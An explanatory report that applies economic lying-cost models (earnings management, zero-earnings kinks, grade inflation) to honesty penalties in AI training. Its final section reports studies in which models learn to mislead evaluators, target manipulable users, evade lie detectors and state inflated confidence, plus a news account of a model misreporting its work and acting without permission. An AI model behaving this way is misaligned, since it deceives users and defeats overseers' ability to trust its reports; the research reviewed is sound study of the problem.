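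Company managers report profits to investors, who set the share price. In Jeremy Stein's 1989 model, a manager who cares about today's price raises this year's profit by giving up more valuable profits later, for example by cancelling a worthwhile investment. Investors can't observe the sacrifice, but they expect it and allow for it in the price.

Suppose raising reported profit by d costs the manager d²/2, and she gains 0.2 for each unit added to the share price. If the price rises one for one with reported profit, she inflates profit by 0.2 and bears a cost of 0.02. Investors subtract 0.2 from the report, so the inflation doesn't raise the share price. She would still lose by stopping, as an analyst with a lying cost would, because investors would continue to subtract 0.2.

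Unlike that analyst, the manager does not have to lie. The company earned the profit it reports, so an auditor finds nothing false in the accounts. The waste is the investments that the company should have made but did not.

Managing expectations can also lead to the opposite distortion. Acharya and Lambrecht (2015) describe insiders who produce less than they could so that outside shareholders will not expect too much from them in future.

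### When investors don't know what the manager wants

Investors can undo the inflation in Stein's model because they know how much the manager gains from a higher price. Paul Fischer and Robert Verrecchia removed this assumption in 2000. Nguyen (2015), in *Reporting Bias*, sets out their model, in which the manager's payoff is

yP − (c/2)(m − t)².

Here P is the share price, m is the reported profit and t is the true profit. Only the manager knows y, her motive for raising the price. This motive can be negative, for instance if she is about to receive options to buy shares at the current price and wants that price to be low.

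If investors raise the price by β for each extra unit of reported profit, she adds βy/c to the truth, but they know only the average of y. Suppose t and y are independent and normally distributed, and t has a variance of 1. If y has a variance of s², the equilibrium response satisfies

β = 1/(1 + β²s²/c²).

β is also the share of the variance in profits that investors learn. With c = 1, they learn everything if they know the motive, 68% if its variance is 1, and 50% if its variance is 4. The less investors trust a report, the less a manager gains by inflating it, so if the average motive is 1, average exaggeration falls from 1 to 0.68 to 0.50 across these three cases.

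When the variance is 4, a manager with a motive of 3 adds 1.5 to her company's earnings of 0.5, and a manager with a motive of 1 adds 0.5 to her company's earnings of 1.5. Both report 2, and investors value both companies at 0.75. They overvalue the first company and undervalue the second, although their valuations are right on average.

The manager can now benefit from being able to exaggerate. Compared with a rule that forces her to be honest, she loses 0.5 if investors know that her motive is 1. If her motive is hidden, with an average of 1 and a variance of 4, she expects to gain about 0.38, because she inflates most when a high price is worth most to her. Managers with hidden motives may therefore oppose honesty rules that managers with known motives would welcome.

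Bertomeu, Cheynel and colleagues estimated a version of this model in *How uncertain is the market about managers’ reporting objectives?*, using American data from 2003 onwards. They combined share prices and reported profits with restatements, which later reveal some exaggerations. They found that exaggeration averaged at most about a quarter of a percent of a company's assets, and concluded that investors' uncertainty about managers' motives is generally small.

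It looks larger when compared with the news investors are waiting for. By their estimates, the information lost to this uncertainty amounts to half to one standard deviation of the true surprise in profits. They also assume that investors interpret reports rationally, so their estimates can't show whether some investors are naive.

### Missing small losses

David Burgstahler and Ilia Dichev found in 1997 that surprisingly few American companies reported small losses and surprisingly many reported small profits. Accountants call this break in the distribution a kink. Burgstahler and Chuk (2015) found kinks in the same data that can't be explained by data scaling or selection, the causes other researchers had suggested.

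Kandel, Kadan and Guttman, in *A Rational Expectations Theory of the Kink in Earnings Reports*, note that managers' pay doesn't seem to jump at zero profit, which counts against the obvious explanation that managers inflate small losses into small profits. In the published version, *A rational expectations theory of kinks in financial reporting*, Guttman, Kadan and Kandel (2006) show that a kink can arise even if pay and true profits have smooth distributions. In their model, companies with very high or very low profits reveal them exactly, while some in between all report the same figure.

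For example, suppose a manager's payoff is the share price minus (m − t)²/2, where m is reported profit and t is true profit, and profits have no upper or lower limit. If every manager's report reveals her true profit, each report is 1 too high and each manager's lying cost is 0.5. Now suppose managers with true profits between −1.4 and −0.4 all report 0.1. If the density of profits rises linearly over this range and the average is −0.775, investors value each of these companies at −0.775. A manager with a true profit of −1.4 then has a payoff of −1.9 whether she reports 0.1 or reveals her profit, and a manager with −0.4 has a payoff of −0.9 either way. All managers between them prefer to report 0.1, and the average lying cost in the group is only 0.42.

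Nobody in this example reports a figure between −0.4 and 0.1, and this gap resembles the missing small losses. The example also has a second gap, between 0.1 and 0.6, which the data don't show. In 1991, for instance, profits of up to 1.5% of a company's market value were 27% more common than expected. Companies with different lying costs would pool at different figures, which could hide the second gap.

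Like other pools in the middle of a scale, this one fails the monotonic D1 test, because it requires investors to treat a report of 0.2 as no better news than a report of 0.1. The theory also doesn't explain why the pool should be at zero, unless investors expect it there. In the rival model of *Discontinuity in Earnings Distributions*, the pooled report is just above the profit investors expected, which need not be zero.

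Chardonnens, Fiechter and Wallmeier (2022), in *The disappearance of the zero-earnings discontinuity*, measured the kink in each year by comparing the number of small profits and losses with a smooth curve. The table covers companies with sales above $2 million, and a small profit or loss is one below 0.5% of market value.

| Year | Small losses compared with the curve | Small profits compared with the curve |
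|---|---|---|
| 1991 | −68% | +60% |
| 1997 | −39% | +45% |
| 2002 | −41% | +7% |
| 2010 | −41% | −11% |
| 2019 | +29% | −11% |

Gilliam, Heflin and Paterson (2015), in *Evidence that the zero-earnings discontinuity has disappeared*, found that the kink at zero earnings vanished soon after the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which made executives personally certify their accounts under threat of severe penalties. That would fit a sharp rise in the lying cost. But in the years before the Act, many internet and biotechnology companies with almost no sales had gone public. Their losses were small relative to their high market values, so they filled the gap just below zero without any change in honesty. When Chardonnens and colleagues excluded these companies, they found that the kink shrank gradually from the 1990s and was large again in some later years.

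They suggest that changes to the New York Stock Exchange's rules may have contributed. Until 1995, making a profit was an important condition for staying listed there. If so, managers did have a reason to avoid even a small loss, and the kink can be explained without self-fulfilling expectations. That would also weaken the case for treating the kink as evidence of pooling in the middle of the scale.

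In Europe, Chardonnens and Wallmeier (2024), in *Kinked accounting?*, found the kink stable from 1988 to 2019, despite audit reforms in 2006 and 2014. European rules on executives' personal responsibility are less strict than American ones, so the lying cost may have risen less. But the kink is also larger in countries whose cultures are less comfortable with uncertainty, where managers may have stronger reasons to avoid reporting a loss.

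### Grades and the highest mark

At many American universities, top grades have become much more common in recent decades. A teacher may want employers to think slightly better of her students than they deserve, but dislike giving a grade she doesn't believe in. She is then in the same position as the analyst who rates shares from 0 to 1, with an A equivalent to a rating of 1. Competition for enrolment fits into this model as a source of bias, because a department that needs students has a reason to please them.

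The model can explain why many students get an A, but it can explain why the share has grown only if the bias has risen or the lying cost has fallen. If ability is spread evenly and k = 1, raising the bias from 0.25 to 0.5 increases the share of As from 34% to 61%. Halving k from 2 to 1 at a bias of 0.5 has almost the same effect, increasing the share from 37% to 61%. Transcripts don't show the bias or the lying cost, so the model could fit almost any increase.

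Better students could produce the same grades without exaggeration. Suppose teachers honestly give an A to everyone with ability above 0.66. If enough students improve, the share of As again rises from 34% to 61%. Grades would also bunch at the top, because A is the highest grade.

An exam of constant difficulty that teachers don't mark could distinguish the two explanations. If the bias has doubled, the average ability of students with an A falls from 0.83 to 0.70, and their exam results should fall too. If students have improved and the standard is unchanged, A students' results should not fall.

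The cutoff equilibrium also predicts a gap just below the top, so an A-minus should be rarer than either an A or a B. Honest grading of better students wouldn't produce such a gap. A mixture of strict and lenient teachers could fill it, so its absence would be only weak evidence against the equilibrium.

### How to distinguish lying costs from credulity

The three cases differ in what researchers can observe and what they have to assume.

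| | Bias | Lying cost | Naive audience | Top of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts | Visible in pay and underwriting ties | Assumed | Visible in small trades | Visible |
| Company accounts | Partly visible in pay | Assumed, though restatements reveal some lies | Assumed absent in the models above | None |
| Grades | Assumed | Assumed | Unknown | Visible |

Predictable losses among investors show that some are naive, because strategic investors would have discounted the reports correctly on average. But senders may still face lying costs. To measure lying costs and naivety separately, researchers need to vary one and hold the other constant.

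Researchers could compare how much the same analyst inflates ratings of shares that individuals trade heavily with how much she inflates ratings of shares that institutions dominate. In the earlier example with both restraints, halving the naive share raised the markup by a third. If the lying cost were ten times as high, halving the naive share would barely change the markup. If an analyst inflated more for a more sophisticated audience, that would be evidence that readers' credulity restrains her. Malmendier and Shanthikumar found that about 16% of the brokers they could classify served only institutions. Those brokers offer a possible comparison, although individuals often see their reports too.

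A change in penalties that applied to some senders before others, and left their audience the same, would provide the other half of the test. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act is a poor example because so much else changed around 2002. If a regulator introduced a new penalty in stages and chose at random which firms faced it first, it could measure directly how much a higher lying cost reduces exaggeration.

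## Honesty penalties in the training of AI systems

Developers of AI systems can choose the lying cost, unlike researchers who study analysts or managers. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn partly through *reinforcement learning*. The model writes answers, each answer receives a numerical reward, and training makes highly rewarded answers more likely. Developers can lower the reward for false answers and compare models trained with different penalties.

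Studies that train AI systems with honesty penalties describe those penalties as rewards, not as lying costs. The comparison with lying-cost theory is therefore this report's inference, except where a study makes it explicitly.

### Translating the theory

| In the theory | In training |
|---|---|
| State | How likely the answer is to be right, given the system's internal evidence |
| Claim | The confidence that the system states |
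| Bias | Extra reward for pleasing raters or seeming to complete the task |
| Lying cost, k | The penalty's weight times the chance that a checker catches the falsehood |
| Naive receivers | Raters and users who take answers at face value |

Suppose a system answers a question and states a confidence c between 0 and 1. Given its internal evidence, the answer is right with probability p. Raters believe c and prefer confident answers, which adds sc to the reward. A checker examines a fraction d of the answers and subtracts w(c − z)², where z is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The checker never sees p, but the average penalty is

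wd[(c − p)² + p(1 − p)].

The second term doesn't depend on c, so the system in effect faces the squared lying cost from earlier sections, with k = wd. The confidence that earns the highest reward is

c = p + s/(2k),

or 1 if this is above 1. The table uses s = 0.2 and assumes that every p is equally likely.

| k | Overstatement | Answers given with full confidence | Accuracy of those answers |
|---|---|---|---|
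| 1 | 0.1 | 10% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 20% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 50% | 75% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 100% | 50% |

Doubling the penalty k halves the overstatement but does not eliminate it. When k is no more than s/2, the system claims full confidence in every answer, just as it would without a penalty, so users learn nothing from its stated confidence. The corresponding condition for analysts is b ≥ k + 1/4.

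Raters who discounted claims correctly would not solve the problem. At k = 0.5, the top 32% of answers in the cutoff equilibrium would carry claims of full confidence, instead of the top 20%, and the condition for learning nothing would stay the same.

### Where the bias comes from

Raters seem to reward confidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites a finding by Leng and colleagues that reward models, the programs that score answers during training, often give higher scores to confident answers whether or not they are correct. This trains systems to be overconfident.

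*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compared two kinds of reward. When the reward was an imperfect measure of human approval, systems learned to persuade evaluators even when their answers were wrong. When the reward depended only on correctness, systems gave more correct answers, but people were less able to recognise them, and human approval rose only slightly or even fell. In the question-answering task, these systems' explanations were unconvincing, so evaluators often said they were unsure.

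Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained systems on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the systems learned to identify and target them, and behaved appropriately with everyone else.

An analyst who can't tell which clients are naive has to exaggerate by b/q, which grows as the naive share q falls. A system that can tell users apart can exaggerate by b to each naive user, whatever their share, and report differently to the rest. Educating some users would then no longer harm those who remain naive. But a developer who tested the system on typical users might miss the exaggeration.

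### Penalties for wrong answers

Many developers penalise wrong answers without asking for a stated confidence. The system earns 1 for a correct answer, 0 for saying "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. If it is right with probability q, answering earns q − λ(1 − q) on average, so it should answer only if

q > λ/(1 + λ).

With λ = 1, it should answer if it is more than 50% sure, and with λ = 9, more than 90% sure.

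The calculation assumes that the checker catches every error. Suppose it catches only a fraction d, and the other errors earn 1 like correct answers. The system should then answer if

q > 1 − 1/(d(1 + λ)).

With λ = 1, a checker that catches 80% of errors lowers the threshold from 50% to 37.5%. If the checker catches half or fewer, the system should always guess.

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of reward with λ = 1 in *TruthRL*. They compared it with a reward that gave −1 for both abstaining and answering wrongly, so the system lost nothing by guessing. The table shows averages over four sets of factual questions for an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama model that could consult retrieved documents.

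| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 38% | 54% | 8% |
| Same penalty for abstaining and for errors | 52% | 48% | 0% |
| Penalty for errors only | 44% | 19% | 37% |

The penalty cut errors by more than half. Errors can remain even when the training works, because a system that answers whenever it is more than 50% sure will often be wrong. This system was right about 70% of the time when it answered.

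Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, trained a small language model on difficult mathematics problems, varying the penalty λ. The model gave wrong answers to 11.4% of the problems without a penalty, 6.25% with λ = 1 and 2.75% with λ = 10. At λ = 10 it abstained on about a third of the problems, and about 4% of the answers it did give were wrong.

On logic puzzles, penalties of 1 to 5 reduced errors from about 15% to below 2%, but with a penalty of 20, the system stopped answering. During training with a penalty of 10, it briefly abstained on 97% of the easier puzzles. Later it abstained on only 10% of them, while still declining most of the hard ones. It could still solve puzzles, and further training taught it which ones were worth attempting.

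*KARL* (2026) reports that even with λ = 1, systems can drift into abstaining on every question. Training compares several answers to the same question, so once a system always abstains, all its answers earn the same reward and it stops learning. But the Llama system that Wei and colleagues trained with the same rewards still answered about three quarters of the questions in one of the test sets that *KARL* used, even without documents.

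Unlike the squared lying cost, these penalties are the same for every wrong answer. They work more like the flat fines discussed earlier, which can end lying completely if they are high enough. A high penalty also discourages correct answers, though. An analyst who knows the state can always avoid a fine by telling the truth, but a system that doesn't know in advance which answers are right can be sure of avoiding a penalty only by abstaining.

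### When the penalty doesn't change behavior

In the theory, the sender knows the penalty and responds to it at once. A trained system acts on dispositions shaped by earlier rewards, so it may ignore a penalty it only reads about. Mohamadi and colleagues told 11 leading systems that they would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer and asked them to maximise their expected score. The systems typically abstained less than 1% of the time and still got more than 10% of their answers wrong, even when abstaining would have earned a higher score.

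Even a penalty applied during training may not have its intended strength. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) wanted to let users choose how reliable answers should be. If a user asks for 90% accuracy, the system should answer only when it is at least 90% sure. An earlier attempt by Wu and colleagues used the right penalty for each target, but the system behaved almost identically whatever the target.

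He and colleagues traced the problem to a common training method, which compares several answers to the same question. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose half the answers are wrong and half are abstentions. A penalty of 1 for wrong answers gives rewards of −1 and 0, which this calculation converts to −1 and +1. A penalty of 9 gives rewards of −9 and 0, which also become −1 and +1. The larger penalty has no effect unless the group also contains correct answers, and groups with all three outcomes were rare.

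When He and colleagues removed the division and limited how large the rewards could become, the system did respond to the target. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions on which it abstained rose from about 19% to 49%, and the accuracy of its answers rose from about 68% to 81%. Its answers at the 90% target were therefore still less accurate than the user had asked for. For lying-cost theory, this means we can't infer k from the reward formula alone, because we also need to know how the training method uses the reward.

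### Why high confidence may be uninformative

Language models' stated confidence clusters near the top of the scale. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, asked three language models to answer mathematics problems and state their confidence. Fewer than 5% of the responses gave a confidence below 0.5, and the models often stated high confidence even in wrong answers. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found that overconfidence was worst when a system was genuinely uncertain.

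This looks like the pool of high types in the cutoff equilibrium, but it can arise without any reward for confidence. Wang and colleagues trained one of the systems with a reward of

z − (c − z)²,

where z again shows whether the answer is right. In the notation above, this sets the penalty's weight w to 1 and the reward for confidence s to 0, so the system should report its true probability. Training did bring average confidence closer to average accuracy, but the system became no better at giving its right answers more confidence than its wrong ones. Between an easier and a harder set of problems, its accuracy fell by 39.1% and its average confidence by only 9.7%.

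Wang and colleagues attribute this to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns only from the answers it gives. They prove that the push towards a particular confidence value is proportional to how often the system states that value. A system that almost never says "30% sure" is therefore unlikely to learn that this answer would bring a higher reward. After they trained systems on examples with confidence values spread across the whole scale, the same reinforcement learning produced better calibrated and more informative confidence.

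The analyst in the theory picks the best claim on the whole scale, including claims she has never made. A trained system may never have tried a claim that would earn more reward, so bunching at the top of the scale doesn't show that its reward favours exaggeration. Earlier training may have created the habit, and a later penalty may fail to change it.

The stated confidence also may not always reflect what the system has worked out. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) found that a small set of internal components accounts for much of the overconfidence, and that they respond little to whether the answer is correct. Some overconfident claims may therefore be poor reports of the system's own evidence rather than exaggerations in the theory's sense.

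### Catching lies as well as errors

A penalty for wrong answers punishes honest mistakes as well as lies. To tell them apart, we have to know what the system believes. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) pressures a system to say something false, then asks it about the same fact three times without pressure. It counts the pressured answer as a lie if it contradicts the later ones, and counts evasive answers separately. According to *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), the test has over 1,500 examples, and even leading systems readily lie in it.

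Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, studied what happens when developers use a lie detector to decide which answers to reward. The detector reads the AI system's internal activity. They built 65,000 examples in which a user asks about something mentioned in the system's background information. In one, a company's finance chief asks an app's AI system whether anything has gone wrong lately, and the background information records that the app showed unsuitable content to children. Each example has a truthful answer and a deceptive one that contradicts the background information.

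An undetected lie earned 2, a truthful answer 1 and a detected lie −1. The first of these rewards represents raters who prefer the lie when they don't know it is one, so they are naive receivers in the theory's sense. If the detector catches a fraction d of lies, a lie earns on average

2(1 − d) − d = 2 − 3d,

so lying should pay only if the detector catches less than a third of lies. This calculation is an inference from the rewards. The results were very different. With a training method in which the system tries out its own answers, more than 85% of its answers were deceptive once the detector caught fewer than about 75% of lies.

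The systems had learned to tell lies that the detector missed. The calculation assumes that every lie is equally likely to be caught, as lying-cost theory does when it sets k equal to the fine times the chance of detection. If the sender can influence that chance, an estimate of k based on a detector's average performance before training will be too high.

The amount of deception also depended on the training method. When systems learned only from fixed pairs of answers, without trying out their own, fewer than 25% of their answers were deceptive at realistic detection rates. The incentive to lie was the same, but these systems had less opportunity to discover which lies were rewarded. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, strengthening a penalty for moving too far from an earlier, mostly honest version of the system reduced deception towards zero. This penalty acted much like a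 lying cost, since it applied to departures from honest answers whether or not the detector caught them.

Cundy and Gleave say their approach doesn't remove the incentive to lie, because an undetected lie still gets the highest reward. They recommend detectors that catch more than 90% of lies, and further monitoring with a detector not used in training. They used one dataset, simulated raters and systems with at most 8 billion parameters, so the exact detection rate at which lying becomes predominant may differ in other settings.

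Cundy and Gleave count an answer as deceptive only if it directly contradicts the information given, so a true answer that misleads the user would avoid the penalty, like the truthful but misleading statements discussed earlier.

### How systems report to others

The theory also assumes that sender and receiver have adjusted to each other. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) tested language models as senders in the cheap talk benchmark. They told eight systems the state (a number between 0 and 1), the bias (up to 0.12) and the payoff rule, and collected 39,569 messages.

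Without hints about the equilibrium, the systems conveyed far more information than the most informative cheap talk equilibrium allows. They typically reported the state plus the bias. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of the reports were within 0.002 of that sum. The results were almost the same whether the instructions stressed honesty or told the system to maximise its own payoff. A receiver who had seen enough messages could subtract the bias and learn the state.

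Hasani Balyani and colleagues compare this behavior with cheap talk, not with lying costs. In lying-cost theory, a sender who expects the receiver to believe her adds b/(1 + k). The systems added the full b, which suggests that they expected to be believed and had no lying costs. With k = 1 and a strategic receiver, high types would also add almost b, but low types would add less. At a bias of 0.12, senders in states below about 0.11 would exaggerate by less than 0.10. Hasani Balyani and colleagues found roughly the same exaggeration in every state. Perhaps the systems stated the action they wanted the receiver to take.

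Some systems could describe the cheap talk equilibrium when the researchers told them how many intervals it had, but none adopted it unprompted. Reporting only an interval would have increased the sender's loss against a receiver who had already learned what each message meant on average. The systems weren't trained in this game, so these results don't show what they would do after being rewarded for success in it.

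Other experiments use games in which a system announces a move before choosing one. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) counts any difference between announcement and action as a lie. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025), which compared 18 systems, counts a difference as deception only if it benefits the system. These games involve broken promises rather than exaggerated reports of facts, so they provide little evidence on whether larger exaggerations carry a larger penalty for the system.

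There is less evidence about language models as receivers. *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026) cites Kartik and colleagues on credulity and notes that researchers still disagree about whether language models share such human tendencies. The answer matters for training as well as for use, because if an automated grader takes confident answers at face value, it rewards exaggeration just as a naive human rater would.

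Human users may not learn to discount a chatbot's exaggeration either. A client who reads one analyst for years can compare her forecasts with later prices, but a chatbot's users often never find out whether an answer was right, and a new version may exaggerate by a different amount. Even an experienced user couldn't correct for overconfidence by a fixed amount, because *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* found that it varies with the task. Exaggeration may therefore mislead users where a strategic receiver would correct for it.

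### Rewarding honesty separately

Developers can also try to remove the bias instead of raising the penalty. Willison (2026) quotes a proposal by four OpenAI researchers in which the system follows its normal answer with a "confession" that is rewarded only for honesty. If the system admits to behaving badly, it keeps whatever reward its first answer earned and also gets the reward for confessing.

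Lying-cost theory gives a reason why this might work, although the researchers don't cite it in the passage. An ordinary honesty penalty has to outweigh the reward for pleasing raters or finishing the task. The second answer, the confession, doesn't compete with that reward, so the bias s is zero. The overstatement s/(2k) is then zero for any k above zero, so even a weak penalty should be enough to make the confession honest.

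The researchers present full honesty in confessions as a hypothesis, which depends on a grader that can tell honest confessions from false ones. If the grader accepts a false report of good behavior, that report earns as much as an honest confession would. The experiment by Wang and colleagues also shows that removing the reward for exaggeration doesn't necessarily stop the exaggeration. Confessions don't change the incentive to mislead in the first answer, so they help users only if someone reads the confession and acts on it.

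Honesty remains a problem in the most capable systems. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reported that in September 2026 OpenAI abandoned the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns from internal testing. According to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, the system showed more deception than its predecessor and was not always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done. It was also more likely to go ahead without permission, although better at completing difficult tasks from start to finish.

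A stronger reward for finishing tasks, with the same honesty penalty, would produce this combination because the system would gain more by claiming success. But the reports don't cover how OpenAI rewarded the system or what caused the deception. Developers could test this explanation by training copies of the system with the same honesty penalty but different rewards for finishing tasks, then measuring how often each copy falsely claims to have done something.
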